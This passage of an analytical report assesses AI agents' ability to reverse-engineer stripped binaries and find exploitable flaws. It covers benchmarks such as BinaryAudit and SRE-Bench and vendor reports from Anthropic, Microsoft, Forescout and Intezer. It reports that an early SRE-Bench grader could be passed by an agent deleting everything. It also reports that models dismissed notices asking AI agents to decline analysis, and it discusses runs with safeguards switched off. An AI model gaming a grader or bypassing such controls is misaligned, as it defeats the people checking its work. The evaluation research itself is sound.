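Benchmark authors can also add new backdoors to familiar programs. *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra* (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, 2026) describes BinaryAudit, a benchmark that the software company Quesma built with the reverse engineer Michał Kowalczyk. They added backdoors to four open-source network programs: the web server lighttpd, the DNS and DHCP server dnsmasq, the SSH server Dropbear and the load balancer Sozu. In most tasks, the agent has to say whether a program contains a backdoor and give the address of the function that contains it.

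The flaws are artificial, so BinaryAudit doesn't test whether agents can find the mistakes that developers make. Models trained before the backdoors were created can't have memorized them, but this advantage weakens over time because the tasks are public.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best detection rate in February 2026, at 49%, although Grabowski and colleagues describe the backdoors as relatively obvious. On clean programs, models reported non-existent problems 28% of the time. If one program in 1,000 contained a backdoor, a tool with those two rates would raise about 570 false alarms for each backdoor it found.

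Quesma's leaderboard, *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, now covers 26 models and 33 tasks. The top score is still 49%, which Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview also reached, with 17% false alarms. In its strongest setting, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 46% with no false alarms. That looks like the most useful result, but only some of the 33 tasks use clean programs, so the lack of false alarms could easily be luck. The leading models date from early 2026 or before, so their scores are poor evidence of what agents could do by the autumn. Newer models don't always do better, though. GPT-5.4 scored only 18% in its strongest setting.

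The published example of a successful run also raises doubts about how thoroughly the team stripped the programs. Claude Opus 4.5 found a function called `li_check_debug_header` that could run commands, and cited the name as grounds for suspicion. A stripped library can keep names that other programs need, but the analysis tool labelled this one as debugging information. In at least that task, the agent probably had a clue that stripping would have removed.

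The limits of free tools also affected the choice of programs. Ghidra took 40 minutes to load a web server written in Go and still returned incorrect data, while IDA produced usable code in five minutes. Grabowski and colleagues therefore left out Go programs so that the scores would reflect the agents and not the decompiler. An attacker or analyst with a commercial licence wouldn't face the same restriction.

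### What a model already knows about the program

Models have probably seen the source code of most of these programs in training. Wijayadi and colleagues saw no apparent memorisation of specific vulnerabilities in the transcripts they inspected, and argue that recompiling and stripping the programs reduces contamination. With reasoning switched off, a model recovered 6 of 20 flaws, and it would presumably have recovered more if it had simply remembered them.

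A model can benefit from knowing a program even if it doesn't remember any particular bug in it. If it recognises Ghostscript, a widely used document interpreter, it may already know how the program is organised, which formats it reads and which parts have had security problems before. Error messages and version numbers survive stripping, so programs are often easy to recognise. In one Ghostscript task, Codex described the difference between the two files as a version update and concentrated on newly added checks for PDF files. Readers of a transcript also can't tell whether an idea came from the decompiled code or from memory.

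*SRE-Bench*, an introduction to the benchmark of that name by Columbia University's DAPLab, argues that an agent that has read a program's source can recognise the program instead of analysing it. The lab therefore had experts write new programs. Recognition clearly helped the VEXAIoT agent, which chose an exploit because it knew the IoTGoat exercise.

Recognizing a program can also mislead a model. In BinaryAudit, Claude Opus 4.6 found the planted backdoor in dnsmasq and saw that it ran a shell command, but mistook it for dnsmasq's normal feature of running scripts when it assigns network addresses. The model moved on without checking where the command came from.

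Familiarity probably raises scores in CyberBinGym, where the flaws are part of the published code. Wijayadi and colleagues suggest testing this by obfuscating both versions. Obfuscation would make the programs harder to analyse as well as harder to recognise, so either effect could explain a lower score. Applying the same obfuscation to programs that no model has seen would help separate the two.

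### Differences from a shipped product

CyberBinGym preserves much of what matters in a closed product. The flaws are mistakes that developers made in widely used software, the agent must read optimised machine code, and the updates contain many changes besides the fix.

Comparing the two versions is still easier than comparing many vendor updates, because the team built both under similar settings, while a vendor may change compilers between releases. The rebuilt programs also lack the obfuscation, debugger checks and other code that many proprietary programs contain to hinder analysis.

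The tasks reuse test harnesses from OSS-Fuzz, which pass data straight to the code under test. In a finished product, the attacker may first have to log in, complete a network exchange or get past an earlier check. CyberBinGym also covers only memory errors, which leaves out many router flaws.

The largest difference between these programs and firmware is that every program here already runs. Agents seldom got a target running in ReproBench, and CyberBinGym's recovery rates apply only once the target runs. For Windows software, the agent would also need to know a different operating system and its file formats, which scores on Linux programs don't measure.

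Benchmark authors could narrow some of these gaps without finding any closed software. They could build the same projects for Windows with Microsoft's compiler, or for the MIPS and ARM processors in routers, and test each program with and without obfuscation. Since the flaw would stay the same, these tests would show how much each condition lowers the score. They would not make the code unfamiliar, because the source would still be public.

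## Reverse-engineering tests on programs written for the purpose

An agent working on CyberBinGym may have read its target's source code in training. A benchmark author can avoid this by writing new programs and keeping them private. The author also knows the right answers and doesn't have to infer them from a vendor's update. But the author decides how hard the programs are and what there is to find in them, so the tests may differ from real products in ways that are hard to notice.

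### Contest programs and small test sets

The US defence research agency DARPA used purpose-written programs for its Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended with a final in August 2016. Seven automated systems, built before modern language models, received compiled programs with deliberate flaws. Without human help, they had to find the flaws, exploit them in their rivals' copies and patch their own copies. The programs ran on a small operating system that DARPA created for the contest, which avoided the start-up problems of router firmware.

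In human capture-the-flag (CTF) competitions, players similarly analyse a program written for the event to recover a secret string, the flag. Flags are easy to check automatically, so researchers often use old CTF tasks to test agents. Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humans vs. Machines* that such tests usually record only whether the agent got the flag, which reveals little about how it investigated the program. Players also tend to publish their solutions after a contest, so contamination becomes a problem again.

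Several newer sets consist of small programs made for testing models. CREBench covers cryptographic code, and AgentRE-Bench tests reverse engineering by agents more generally. David and Gervais, who built Patch2Vuln, also made CrackMeBench. It is named after crackmes, practice programs that accept only the right password or serial number. All three sets require more than a single name or type as an answer. SRE-Bench is a much larger test, and its developers put its programs at 30 to 470 times the scale of those in earlier reverse-engineering benchmarks. If scale means lines of code, the earlier programs average somewhere between 36 and 560 lines, which an agent can read in full.

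### Why recovering names or code doesn't prove understanding

Other benchmarks test individual outputs of the analysis. DecompileBench evaluates the code that decompilers produce from compiled functions. REBench tests how well models recover names and types from stripped binaries, and BinMetric covers a range of separate binary-analysis questions. These tests are easy to build because developers can compile open-source code and use the original source as the answer key.

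The libheif bug shows the weakness of this approach. A model could get full marks by reconstructing the faulty function perfectly and naming every variable correctly, without detecting that the line that copies two bytes per pixel copies too much data.

Better names also seem to help strong models less than expected. In a test on two small programs, Doria and colleagues replaced decompiled code with the original source, including its names, types and structure. The three strongest models they tested scored about the same with either version, although they needed to read less code when given the source.

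Meta released ProgramBench in May 2026. According to Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, the agent can run a compiled open-source program but can't read it, and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. An agent can do this without understanding any machine instructions. The four frontier agents that Meta analysed spent 23 to 34% of their actions experimenting with the original program. Such experiments are useful for studying a closed product, but they wouldn't reveal a flaw that appears only for one rare input.

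### What SRE-Bench asks an agent to do

DAPLab built SRE-Bench with UC Berkeley and the evaluation company Vals AI. It came out in August 2026, and its developers later revised the results to include newer models. Reverse engineers spent more than 5,000 hours writing its 19 private programs, averaging 16,900 lines each. In this report's terms, the programs are both closed-source and binary-only. All except the firmware run on Linux, so they fit in ordinary containers.

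| Domain | Target | What the agent has to do | Binaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network protocol | The client for an undocumented encrypted protocol | Write a program that can talk to a live server | 64 |
| Game | A text-based adventure with 20 floors | Trigger six hidden behaviours | 64 |
| File format | A compression program with no way to decompress | Write the missing decoder and restore six archives exactly | 64 |
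| Malware | A harmless imitation of a malicious program | Write a tool that removes its effects and leaves other data intact | 64 |
| Firmware | Software for a fictional microcontroller | Take full control of the emulated device | 6 |

The 262 binaries are different builds of the 19 programs. Half of those outside the firmware domain carry protection, meaning changes that make a program harder to analyse without altering what it does. The developers wrote 44 such mechanisms themselves and combined them in eight ways.

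Each binary has six tasks, for 1,572 in total, and an agent fully solves a binary only if it completes all six. Automatic checks score the result, and the agent gets no feedback on its score while it works. In an early version of the malware test, an agent could succeed by deleting everything, so the grader now plants harmless files and gives no credit if they disappear.

Restoring an archive byte for byte is much closer to a test of understanding than recovering names is, because an agent can't do it without working out every stage of the compression.

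### Two success rates for the same runs

In the public setting, every model used the same simple scaffold and the same analysis tools. Some runs produced no scorable result because the model refused the task on security grounds or the run exceeded the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once.

| Model | Binaries with a graded result | Fully solved | Share of graded binaries | Share of all 262 |
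|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 181 | 149 | 82.3% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 254 | 80 | 31.5% | 30.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 223 | 60 | 26.9% | 22.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 256 | 32 | 12.5% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 262 | 10 | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| Grok 4.5 | 218 | 2 | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 262 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Counting ungraded binaries as failures barely changes the solve rate for most models, but it makes Astra's much lower. Astra solved 149 of its 181 graded binaries, or 82.3%. Including the 81 ungraded binaries reduces its rate to 149 of 262, or 56.9%.

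The 56.9% is the success rate a customer would have got from the public version of Astra with this scaffold, since a refusal is no more useful to a customer than a wrong answer. The 82.3% is a better guide to what the model can do when it carries out the task, so it is more relevant to someone worried about an attacker who gets around the refusals. It would be too high if the 81 ungraded binaries were harder than the graded ones. Had Astra solved all 81, its rate would have been 87.8%.

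The available breakdown shows little sign of such a bias. Astra has no graded result for 40 of the 128 protected binaries and 41 of the other 134, about 31% of each group. GPT-5.6 Sol has only eight ungraded runs. Going by its average scores with and without them, six were in the network-protocol domain, where it does very well. Refusals may therefore depend more on how a task sounds than on its difficulty.

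DAPLab's public leaderboard, hosted by Vals AI, counts ungraded runs as zero. Its 1 September 2026 update covers five models, with GPT-5.6 Sol first, and does not yet include Astra. Under the leaderboard's rule, Astra's score would drop from 82.3% to 56.9%, but it would still lead by a wide margin.

### Runs without safeguards or a budget cap

Five models also ran in internal settings, with their cyber safeguards switched off and no limit on spending. Each model made four attempts at every binary. In the table, pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt, and each domain column averages the published pass@1 figures across the four programming languages.

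| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | Protocol | File format | Game | Malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.2% | 94.5% | 99.6% | 68.4% | 88.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82.1% | 98.1% | 89.8% | 99.6% | 53.5% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.8% | 68.7% | 94.1% | 93.8% | 12.5% | 20.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 53.9% | 61.8% | 98.4% | 99.6% | 5.1% | 8.2% |

(The fifth, GPT-5.6 Cyber, scored 56.8% and 72.5%.)

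Astra solved 260 of the 262 binaries at least once, so the test can measure little further improvement in stronger models. In August, the strongest model had fully solved fewer than a third of them.

Some of that change comes from the test conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 31.5% in the public setting and 55.8% in the internal one. The larger budget and different agent software probably explain the gap. Refusals can't explain much of it, because only eight runs were ungraded. More reasoning also helps, as Sol solved 5.8% at its medium setting and 55.8% at its maximum. But Astra, the newer model, is also clearly better. At its medium setting, it solved 72.2% while producing about a seventh as much text as Sol did at its maximum.

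The lead over Opus 5.5 is harder to interpret. Opus 5.5 ran in Claude Code and scored 82.1% with a sentence added to the malware prompt to explain how the grader judges a cleanup. Without that sentence, it scored 76.3%, a difference almost as large as the gap between the two models.

The pass@4 figures also depend on a grader that has the correct answer. Astra succeeded in all four attempts on 191 binaries and failed all four on 2. On the remaining 69, it submitted both correct and incorrect solutions, and nobody has tested whether it could tell them apart. An outsider studying a closed product has no such grader, which matters most for flaws that don't cause a visible crash.

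### Names, compiler settings and protection

SRE-Bench includes several builds of each program, so it can vary one condition at a time. In the August results, removing function names lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score by about half a point out of six. The older GPT-5.5's score fell much more, from 2.53 to 1.14.

Compiler optimisation and static linking made little difference to scores. Sol lost 0.08 points when the developers turned on optimisation, and 0.04 when they linked the program statically, which copies library code into the file so that the analyst must work out which parts are the program's own. Neither change moved any model's score by more than 0.39 points. Human analysts conventionally regard both as major obstacles, so difficulty for people is a poor guide to difficulty for agents. Tests that turn off optimisation, as *Veritas* does, may be less artificial for a language model than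 they look, although *Veritas* also uses conventional program analysis, which could be more sensitive to optimisation.

DAPLab takes this as a sign that agents rely on pattern-matching instead of reasoning about what the code means. The result doesn't really support that, because an agent that followed the meaning of each instruction would also do about equally well on optimised and unoptimised code. The drop in performance on stripped binaries is better evidence that agents rely on superficial clues, but it was fairly small for the stronger model.

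Protection had a much larger effect in August. With the other build settings held constant, it cut Sol's average score from 4.69 to 2.50 and Claude Opus 5's from 3.07 to 0.33. Astra, however, averaged 5.73 out of 6 on the protected binaries for which it has a graded result. With protection, the cost per point still rose by half for Astra, more than tripled for Sol and increased about fifteenfold for Claude Fable 5.1.

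Astra's result is bad news for vendors that rely on such measures to keep outsiders from studying their products. But it covers one set of home-made protections on Linux, which the developers describe as early-stage, so a mature commercial product might hold up better. The developers also tried adding notices that ask AI agents to decline the job. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 dismissed the notices at once, and in one configuration a notice helped an agent find the protected code.

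### A small private program, a modified gzip and a large private program

SRE-Bench argues that a good test needs programs that are both unfamiliar and large. To check this, it gave two models the same kind of compression task with three programs, each in eight unprotected builds. The first was a new program of about 1,100 lines. The second was gzip, a widely used open-source compressor, with about 200 important lines changed. The third was the large private compressor from the main benchmark.

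| Program | Model | Builds fully solved | Average cost | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, private | GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 of 8 | $0.90 | 4.5 min |
| Small, private | GPT-5.5 | 8 of 8 | $1.60 | 7.0 min |
| Modified gzip | GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 of 8 | $2.19 | 9.9 min |
| Modified gzip | GPT-5.5 | 8 of 8 | $2.78 | 10.8 min |
| Large, private | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 of 8 | $31.45 | 94.6 min |
| Large, private | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 8 | $24.37 | 97.4 min |

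The small program shows that novelty alone doesn't make a task hard. This is a problem for small purpose-built sets because two models of very different ability can both get perfect scores. The modified gzip shows the same for a real program in use for decades, which the developers attribute to recognition.

That explanation is plausible, but gzip may simply be the easier program. It uses one well-known compression method, while the large private program combines six modified methods with its own error correction. A fairer comparison would use a private compressor of gzip's size and complexity, but the ablation doesn't include one. It also doesn't include a large program with public source, which is the combination CyberBinGym uses.

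The ablation is therefore good evidence that size and complexity matter, and weaker evidence about contamination. It also supports a practical rule for benchmark authors, which is that changing a few hundred lines of a public program doesn't make it a hard test.

### How far the results carry over to real products

Judging by the program descriptions, SRE-Bench's 262 binaries appear to come from only five designs, each written in three or four programming languages. The game, for example, behaves identically in all its versions. Four designs account for 256 of the binaries, so one design that happens to suit a model can move its score by almost 25 percentage points. Mythos 5.1 scored 53.9% because it solved nearly everything in two domains and almost nothing in two others. A benchmark with a different mix could have given it 10% or 95%.

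The firmware domain is smaller still, with a single design, three languages and six binaries. Astra, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 solved all six in every attempt. SRE-Bench gave the agents an emulator written to match its invented chip, while agents in ReproBench had to get the firmware running themselves. Comparing these results with the 5.3% in ReproBench therefore doesn't show that firmware is no longer difficult.

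None of the tasks requires the agent to find a programmer's mistake. The developers designed the game's hidden behaviours and the steps towards controlling the microcontroller, and know that they can be reached. An agent looking for vulnerabilities has to understand the program first, so a high score on these tests removes one reason to expect failure. But the agent also has to notice that something is wrong, without knowing whether the program has any flaws.

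The developers also take the August results as a sign that skill in source-code security doesn't carry over to compiled programs. But the comparisons of builds and programs vary the names, compiler settings, protection and target, and never give an agent the source. Writing a decoder for an unfamiliar format with six compression methods would be hard even with the source, so low scores could reflect that difficulty as much as the missing source. Astra's results also make the claim less convincing.

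Keeping the programs private protects the test from contamination, but it also prevents outsiders from inspecting them or checking the grading for errors. The protection may also weaken over time. Each time an agent runs through a provider's service, parts of the program are sent to the provider's computers, so the protection depends on nobody using records of these runs for training.

Some co-authors of the revised paper work at laboratories whose models it ranks. The runs without safeguards would hardly have been possible without them, and automatic grading leaves less room for favouritism than a human judge would. Still, those runs produced the highest scores in the paper and are the hardest for anyone else to repeat. The developers estimate that the internal runs would have cost about $566,000. Press coverage doesn't add independent confirmation. *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer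 software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026) cites OpenAI for the same 88.0% and 99.2%. The public runs are better evidence for ranking the models because they all used one scaffold, and they also put Astra far ahead.

### Agents and people on the same two programs

SRE-Bench ranks models against one another. To compare models with people, Doria and colleagues reused two programs from an earlier study with 48 participants. RPC, which uses its own network protocol, and Secrets, which manages encrypted files, both contain security flaws. People and agents could read the programs in the IDA disassembler but not run them. Each then wrote an explanation, which earned up to seven points for understanding.

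Nine models tried each program five times. The human reference is the ten people with the most points per minute on each program.

| | RPC | Secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Ten best people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Middle 28 people | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |

For GPT-5.5 Pro, Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, a statistical test ruled out a deficit of more than one point on either program. None of the other six models passed the test on both programs. The three that passed took about 11 minutes per program, while the best people took 75 minutes on RPC and 47 on Secrets. The researchers had picked those people partly for their speed, so the gap in speed between the models and a typical analyst would be even larger.

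GPT-5.1 graded the explanations and agreed with the consensus of three human reviewers on 94.5% of a sample of 200 judgments, which is accurate enough for differences this large. Contamination is a bigger worry, because the programs and their source code were public before some of the models finished training. Doria and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule it out.

The small size of the programs also limits how far the result generalizes. GPT-5.5 Pro matched the best people on this test, while GPT-5.5, a different version of the model, fully solved only 3.8% of SRE-Bench. The two tests differ in many ways, but the gap is a reason not to judge an agent's ability on large products from its performance on small programs.

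Agents also explore programs differently from people. On RPC, 82% of the strong agents' moves went to a function with no direct connection to the last one, compared with 7% for the best people (both medians). When people opened a function, they had already seen it 86% of the time, compared with 8% for the agents. Both groups eventually looked at about the same share of the program. The agents seem to collect as much code as they can and then reason about all of it at once, a strategy the researchers call greedy fetching.

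Weaker models often failed to collect the code they needed. Gemma 4, a fairly small open-weight model, averaged 3.2 points on RPC when it had to request functions one at a time. It averaged 6.8, as good as the best people, when its prompt contained the whole decompiled program. A low score in a reverse-engineering test can therefore reflect poor tool use more than poor understanding of code.

Greedy fetching works only if the code fits in the model's context window. Doria and colleagues decompiled 4,000 real programs to see how many would fit into a window of a million tokens, among the largest in their test. They found that 1.9% of the Linux system programs and 39.1% of the Windows applications were too big. An agent can still analyse a larger program by choosing what to read and keeping notes. The human participants renamed functions and added comments in IDA throughout. The strong agents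 had tools to do the same, but the best runs never used them.

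## Reports of AI systems analysing real closed products

AI developers and security companies also run their systems on commercial products and publish some of what they find. These products are large, and their source code is rarely in models' training data. But each company chooses its own targets and decides which results to release, so the reports are observations rather than results on a fixed set of tasks.

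Five reports from 2026 give enough detail to examine. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes flaws that Anthropic's model found in closed browsers, operating systems and phone firmware. Microsoft searched parts of Windows. The security company Forescout examined the network software inside connected devices and, in a separate experiment, adapted an exploit to a second industrial controller. Intezer, another security company, had agents write new source code for three existing programs.

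| Company | Target | What people contributed | Reported result | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Closed browsers, operating systems and phone firmware | Prompts, and a review of each report before it went to the vendor | Vulnerabilities and exploits, number not given | Anthropic and its contractors |
| Microsoft | Windows networking and authentication, with the source | Researchers used the system in their own search | 16 new flaws, 4 of them critical | Microsoft |
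| Forescout | 10 network stacks, some without source | Search rules, guidance, about 80 hours of validation | 99 flaws, 66 of them new | Forescout; Siemens identified affected products |
| Forescout | A WAGO industrial controller | Repeated guidance | A known exploit working on a second model | Forescout, on the real device |
| Intezer | Slack, Apple's Finder and a piece of malware | Five criteria for success | Rebuilt programs, two with gaps | Intezer |

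### From a stripped program to source code

Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic first have Mythos Preview write plausible source code for a stripped program. They then give an agent both the reconstruction and the original program and ask it to find vulnerabilities, checking its ideas against the original where appropriate. They report remote attacks that could shut down servers, firmware flaws that gave them full control of smartphones, and exploit chains that raise a user's privileges on desktop operating systems.

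Penligent, a security vendor, seems too strict in objecting that searching reconstructed source is not proof of true binary-only research. The product's owner supplied no source, and human analysts also read a decompiler's output before they go back to the machine code. Penligent has better reason to doubt that the public evidence shows a stable method that works at scale. A mistake in the reconstruction can hide a flaw or create one that the product doesn't have, and Carlini and colleagues don't report how often either happens. They could rely on a sanitizer to expose false reports of memory errors in open-source programs, but not in a closed browser.

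In Intezer's experiment, the most detailed figures on reconstruction accuracy are for TinyTurla-NG, malware that gives attackers hidden access to a computer. According to Help Net Security's *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack*, Codex led the work using GPT-5.6 Sol, with Kimi K3 in supporting roles. The agents wrote about 3,100 lines of source. The compiled result has 1,072 functions, compared with 1,041 in the original, and is less than 2% larger. BinDiff matched 1,034 of the original functions and rated the two files 92.8% similar.

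That score probably overstates how well the agents did. They wrote fewer than three lines per function, so many functions in both files are likely to be standard routines that the compiler adds to any program. BinDiff would match those even if the agents had misunderstood everything else. The score can also be high despite a small difference that matters for security, like the one between the faulty and repaired libheif functions.

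Intezer's researchers call the score "a statement about shape", and they checked behaviour separately by comparing each rebuilt function with its original in a readable translation of the machine code. This comparison better tests whether the agents understood the program, although Intezer ran it on its own work.

The Slack result is more striking but easier to misread. The rebuilt program ran well enough for the team to add a feature that completes the user's sentences. However, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) lists Slack among the applications that run on V8, which means much of its code reaches users as JavaScript. Slack shortens the names in that code but leaves the structure intact, and the code is much easier to read than machine code. Most of the client's 500,000 or more functions also come from third-party libraries, which Claude identified.

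Slack's server isn't available for download, so the agents built a substitute from Slack's documentation and the real app's network traffic. Agents can evidently do some of the work that makes phone apps hard to package, although this substitute may not handle malformed requests as Slack's server would. The rebuilt Finder still had gaps where the original depends on other macOS services or on files stored online.

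Intezer didn't publish the time or cost of any of the three rebuilds. It advises vendors to obfuscate their programs. In SRE-Bench, obfuscation made GPT-6 Astra's work more expensive but rarely stopped it.

### Findings that outsiders can't yet check

None of Anthropic's closed-source findings had been patched and made public when the April post appeared, so the company published hashes of two files as evidence that it had such findings. The post's appendix identifies both as PoCs, one that bypasses a smartphone's lock screen and one that remotely disables an operating system. Carlini and colleagues promised to replace each hash with the file itself within 135 days of reporting the flaw to its vendor.

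If Anthropic had reported both flaws by 7 April, the day of the post, that period would have ended by 20 August. The post still showed only the hashes on 17 July, and it is unclear whether either document has appeared since.

A hash will let Anthropic show that it had a particular file in April, but Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the file could be empty. Publishing both files would still not show how much help the model had, and two PoCs would cover only a small sample of the browsers, phones and operating systems mentioned in the post.

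Anthropic's later records don't settle the matter because its *About this dashboard* limits the programme to open-source software. On 2 November 2026, the company listed 5,087 flaws that it had disclosed to 680 projects, and developers had patched 629 of the flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94.2% of them, which is good evidence that Claude models find real flaws in open-source code. The dashboard also uses a longer form of the hash than the April post, so nobody can look up the two closed-source files there.

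Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers closed-source products only where Anthropic is authorised to test them, which limits the products it can report on. Vendors that authorise testing through bug-bounty programmes probably have better security than makers of cheap cameras that never respond to researchers. Claude's results on authorised products may therefore understate its ability to find vulnerabilities in other products.

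For flaws reported from January 2027, Anthropic aims to share details after 30 days if the flaw is serious and 45 days otherwise, or sooner if a patch comes out. Flaws reported before then keep a 90-day deadline. If Anthropic keeps to the new schedule, outsiders should be able to check its closed-source claims sooner.

Microsoft can confirm flaws in Windows directly because it owns the code. Its system, MDASH, uses more than 100 specialised agents and several models. Microsoft reports that MDASH helped researchers find 16 new vulnerabilities, including critical ones in the Windows kernel's networking code and in a service that sets up encrypted connections. These are a vendor's claims about its own tool, but Microsoft has little reason to invent critical flaws in its own product. The existence of the flaws is therefore easier to believe than any claim about how much MDASH contributed.

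The agents had Microsoft's private source, so the result gives almost no information about an attacker who has only the compiled files.

Much of the other AI work on closed products probably also involves owners who have the source code. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a group of partners and more than 40 other organisations, which could use it on their own systems and on open-source software. Partners could not share their findings freely at first, but Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone’s on notice* reports that Anthropic later revised its confidentiality policy to let them inform other companies and the public. Results from dozens of owners would be valuable, especially if they included products in which the model found nothing.

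### Successes without a count of attempts

An open-source example in Anthropic's April post shows why a list of successes can't provide a success rate. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, in a run that cost less than $50. That run was one of a thousand, which together cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Carlini and colleagues point out that the $50 figure makes sense only in hindsight, since nobody knew beforehand which run would succeed.

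The post gives neither the number of runs on closed products nor the number of those products in which the model found nothing, so readers can't tell whether the phone exploit took ten attempts or ten thousand. Its total of thousands of serious vulnerabilities combines open-source and closed-source software.

Even a count of findings can be unreliable. In November, Anthropic lowered three of the totals on its dashboard, partly because many of the flaws it had reported were duplicates. Those flaws were in open-source programs, where anyone can look up the faulty line, and duplicates are harder to recognise in stripped code.

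The reports are also a poor basis for comparing models. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier (2026) says it is unclear how much of an advance Mythos Preview represents, because the security company Aisle replicated many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper models. Those examples must have been open-source ones, since Anthropic had not released the details of the others. Anyone replicating a published flaw also has the considerable advantage of knowing that there is something to find. A fair comparison would test both models on the same closed products, without hints about where to look, and count failures as well as successes.

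Cheng and colleagues, who include several people behind the April post, accept part of this criticism. In May, they called the earlier search for zero-days a qualitative evaluation and wrote that precise measurement requires benchmarks. They then tested Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, ExploitGym and a set of blockchain contracts. The first two contain only open-source targets, and blockchain contracts are very different from phone firmware, so the new scores did not measure the model's claimed abilities with closed products.

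The dates of the reports also can't establish a trend, because Anthropic's April report on phones and Forescout's November report on network software involve different products, models and amounts of human work. If more reports appear next year, that may be partly because more companies are doing this kind of analysis.

The reports do establish that some tasks are possible. One genuine exploit is enough to show that an agent can work from a stripped commercial program, however many failures came before it. Until a first success, people could reasonably doubt this. Someone else still has to be able to examine the exploit and confirm that it is genuine, which is why the unpublished files matter.

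### 33 of 82 known flaws

Forescout's study comes closer to a measurement, because the researchers compared their results with a list of known flaws. It covers ten TCP/IP stacks, the software that lets devices communicate over a network. Manufacturers build the same stack into many products, including medical and industrial equipment. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cuts Vulnerability Discovery from Nine Months to 90 Hours* describes the targets as a mix of open-source software and proprietary binaries.

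The system combines Claude models with conventional tools. According to Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices with no vendor left to patch*, scanners first flag suspicious code patterns, and agents then assess whether an attacker could reach and exploit each one. The system then tries to run the software and trigger the flaw, with researchers helping where needed. The process produced 362 findings, or 312 without duplicates, of which testing and review confirmed 99.

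The system rediscovered 33 of 82 known flaws, or 40%. Anthropic's April post has no equivalent figure, because it doesn't list the flaws that the model missed. The 40% is still only part of what a benchmark would provide, because the 82 are flaws that earlier researchers noticed, and they may be easier to find than those that everyone has missed.

The test also somewhat favoured the system. Forescout's staff wrote 32 search rules using records from earlier investigations. Seven of the ten stacks had been part of Forescout's earlier *Project Memoria*, which reported 97 vulnerabilities in 14 stacks. If the 82 known flaws come largely from that project, some of the rules may describe the same flaws the system rediscovered. Descriptions of these flaws may also have been in the models' training data. The system still missed 60% under these conditions, which suggests that it overlooks a great deal.

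Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals twice, and the same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how many flaws remain. Suppose the earlier researchers found *a* flaws, the AI system found *b*, and *m* were in both groups. If the two searches were independent and every flaw were equally easy to find, the total would be about

*N* = *ab* / *m* = (82 × 99) / 33 = 246

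The two searches together found 148 different flaws, so an estimated total of 246 would leave about 98 undiscovered. Neither assumption behind the estimate really holds. Shared rules and preference for obvious memory errors would make the overlap between the searches too large and the estimate too low. The system did find memory errors in traffic-handling code more easily than mistakes in logic or design. If the known flaws come from only some of the ten stacks, the estimate also assumes that the system did equally well on the others. The figure of 246 therefore illustrates the kind of estimate that a list of known flaws makes possible, but it is a poor basis for planning.

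Help Net Security doesn't split the 40% between source code and compiled targets, so the figure also can't be used as a success rate for binary-only work. If half of the 82 flaws were in compiled stacks, the system could have found anywhere from none to 33 (80%) of those 41 and still found 40% overall.

In the study, automated inspection of compiled software cost about six times as much as inspection of source code and took about twice as long, partly because the tools had to reconstruct readable code first. The difference would hardly matter to an attacker, because inspecting all ten stacks cost only $935. If three of them were compiled, the average would be about $37 for a stack with source and $224 for one without.

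Infosecurity Magazine's figure of $2.58 per finding understates the cost per flaw, because it is $935 divided by all 362 initial findings, most of which the researchers never confirmed. Forescout estimates total model costs, including tests that ran the software, at between $1,200 and $2,300. That works out at $18 to $35 for each of the 66 new flaws, excluding the cost of paying people to check them.

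Siemens has identified affected building controllers in three of its product lines, the clearest outside confirmation in any of these reports. However, a closed controller may contain an open-source stack, so this doesn't prove that the system can find flaws without source code. Forescout reported 54 of the new flaws, which it believed still affected current versions. Several projects have released fixes, but the names of three stacks remain secret while their developers investigate.

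The system found seven further flaws in the firmware of a discontinued wireless access point, including administrator passwords that the owner can't change. The access point's manufacturer no longer operates, so no vendor can acknowledge the flaws or release a repaired version for a differential test. Outsiders who want to check the findings would have to obtain the old firmware or one of the devices.

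### How much people helped

The headline comparison in Forescout's study is 90 hours with AI against about nine months of manual analysis. Automated analysis took about ten of those hours, and validation took the other 80. The 90 hours exclude the time spent building the system, writing its rules and preparing environments to run the software. The earlier manual project also covered more stacks, and its results helped with the AI project. AI very likely saved the team a lot of time, but less than the two figures imply.

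Accounts of Mythos Preview suggest much less human help. In the model's system card, which thezvi quotes in *Claude Mythos #2*, Anthropic writes that the model found zero-days in closed-source software "with minimal human steering". The April post describes more involvement in some cases. For instance, after the model had produced exploits for several browsers, researchers worked with it to make them more severe. The post doesn't specify whether those browsers were open or closed source.

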